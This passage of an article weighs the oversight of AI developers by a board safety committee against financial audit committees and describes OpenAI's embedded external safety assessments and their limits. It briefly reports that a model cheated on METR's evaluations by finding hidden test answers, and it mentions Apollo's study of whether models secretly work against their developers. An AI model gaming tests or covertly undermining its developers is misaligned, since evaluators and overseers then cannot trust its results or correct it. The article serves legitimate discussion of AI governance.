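Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, thought that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's objection is more serious for a non-executive director, because the accord may bring directors better reports but does nothing about rivals' upcoming launches, which are the executives' main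 reason for hurrying.

### Why an audit committee can rely on its auditor

The accord borrows its design from financial reporting, where a board committee has long received reports from internal and external auditors. At a listed British company, the audit committee should have at least three independent non-executives (two at smaller companies), at least one of them with recent and relevant financial experience. The committee itself is easy to copy, but much of its strength comes from the laws and standards that apply to the people who report to it.

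| | Accounts of a listed UK company | Safety at a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the outside checker | Shareholders, usually on the board's recommendation | The developer |
| Access to information | A legal right to see the books and get answers from staff | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Lying to the checker | A crime, with up to two years in prison | No equivalent crime specific to AI safety |
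| Standards for the work | Accounting and auditing standards with legal backing | No common standard that every developer must follow |
| What the public sees | Annual accounts with the auditor's opinion | Reports in different formats, sometimes with redactions |

In the UK, most of the rights come from the Companies Act 2006. Under section 498, auditors who don't get all the information they need must say so in their published report. Investors would take such a statement as a serious warning, so executives have a reason to cooperate. The requirement also means that audit committee members don't have to work out for themselves what the finance director has left out.

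Agreed standards are what an AI safety committee most lacks. Accountants have agreed rules for what counts as revenue, but when the outside evaluator METR (2026) measured in June how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated, for instance by finding hidden test answers, more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Even a capable and honest assessor could not have given a director one reliable number.

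METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. A company whose press office had to approve the auditor's opinion on its accounts would face a scandal. Some confidentiality is reasonable because publishing a weakness might help an attacker, but a board committee could receive the full findings while the public received a shorter version.

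Financial audits also fail. KPMG audited HBOS and raised no public alarm before the bank collapsed, and the Financial Reporting Council closed its investigation of the firm in 2017 without bringing a case. So copying the whole financial audit system wouldn't necessarily make AI developers safe. But a safety committee today has fewer reasons to trust an outside report than an audit committee does.

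### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Later that month OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles included giving the company time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI announced the first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

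- **METR** is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It is looking partly for failures that the company's own tests missed, and sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Apollo Research** is investigating whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
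- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation over six weeks, beginning in December.
- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

The assessors can see records of training runs, unreleased models and monitoring data, which is much better evidence than a board would normally get. They may therefore find problems long before a model reaches the SSC for its final review. Mowshowitz points out that no law required OpenAI to invite them.

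Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms unusually clearly. Transluce isn't taking payment and has editorial control of its report. But OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the pilot includes at least one such model.

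The SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so its directors will know if an internal model behaves badly in Transluce's tests, even when the public doesn't. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. Transluce has promised to say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, much as a British auditor must report missing information.

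The terms for talking to employees are less promising. Apollo can have substantive conversations with staff on a list OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI first, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

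A researcher who wants to warn an assessor about a dangerous test may not want the company to know. The dismissals of three safety researchers in October probably increased that reluctance. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators and now calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages.

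OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the approved list. Caution is sensible in a first pilot, particularly with access to systems that a rival or a foreign government would want to steal. Transluce expects to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

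The limits may still affect what the directors can learn. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If so, the SSC could receive an honest report that neither clears a model nor gives the directors a firm reason to stop it.

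The SSC doesn't have to accept a scope that executives negotiated. It could ask each assessor which questions they couldn't answer and why, then refuse to approve the next major release until the company had provided the missing access. It would have to use its veto to get that information because, unlike an audit committee, it has no auditor with a legal right to it.
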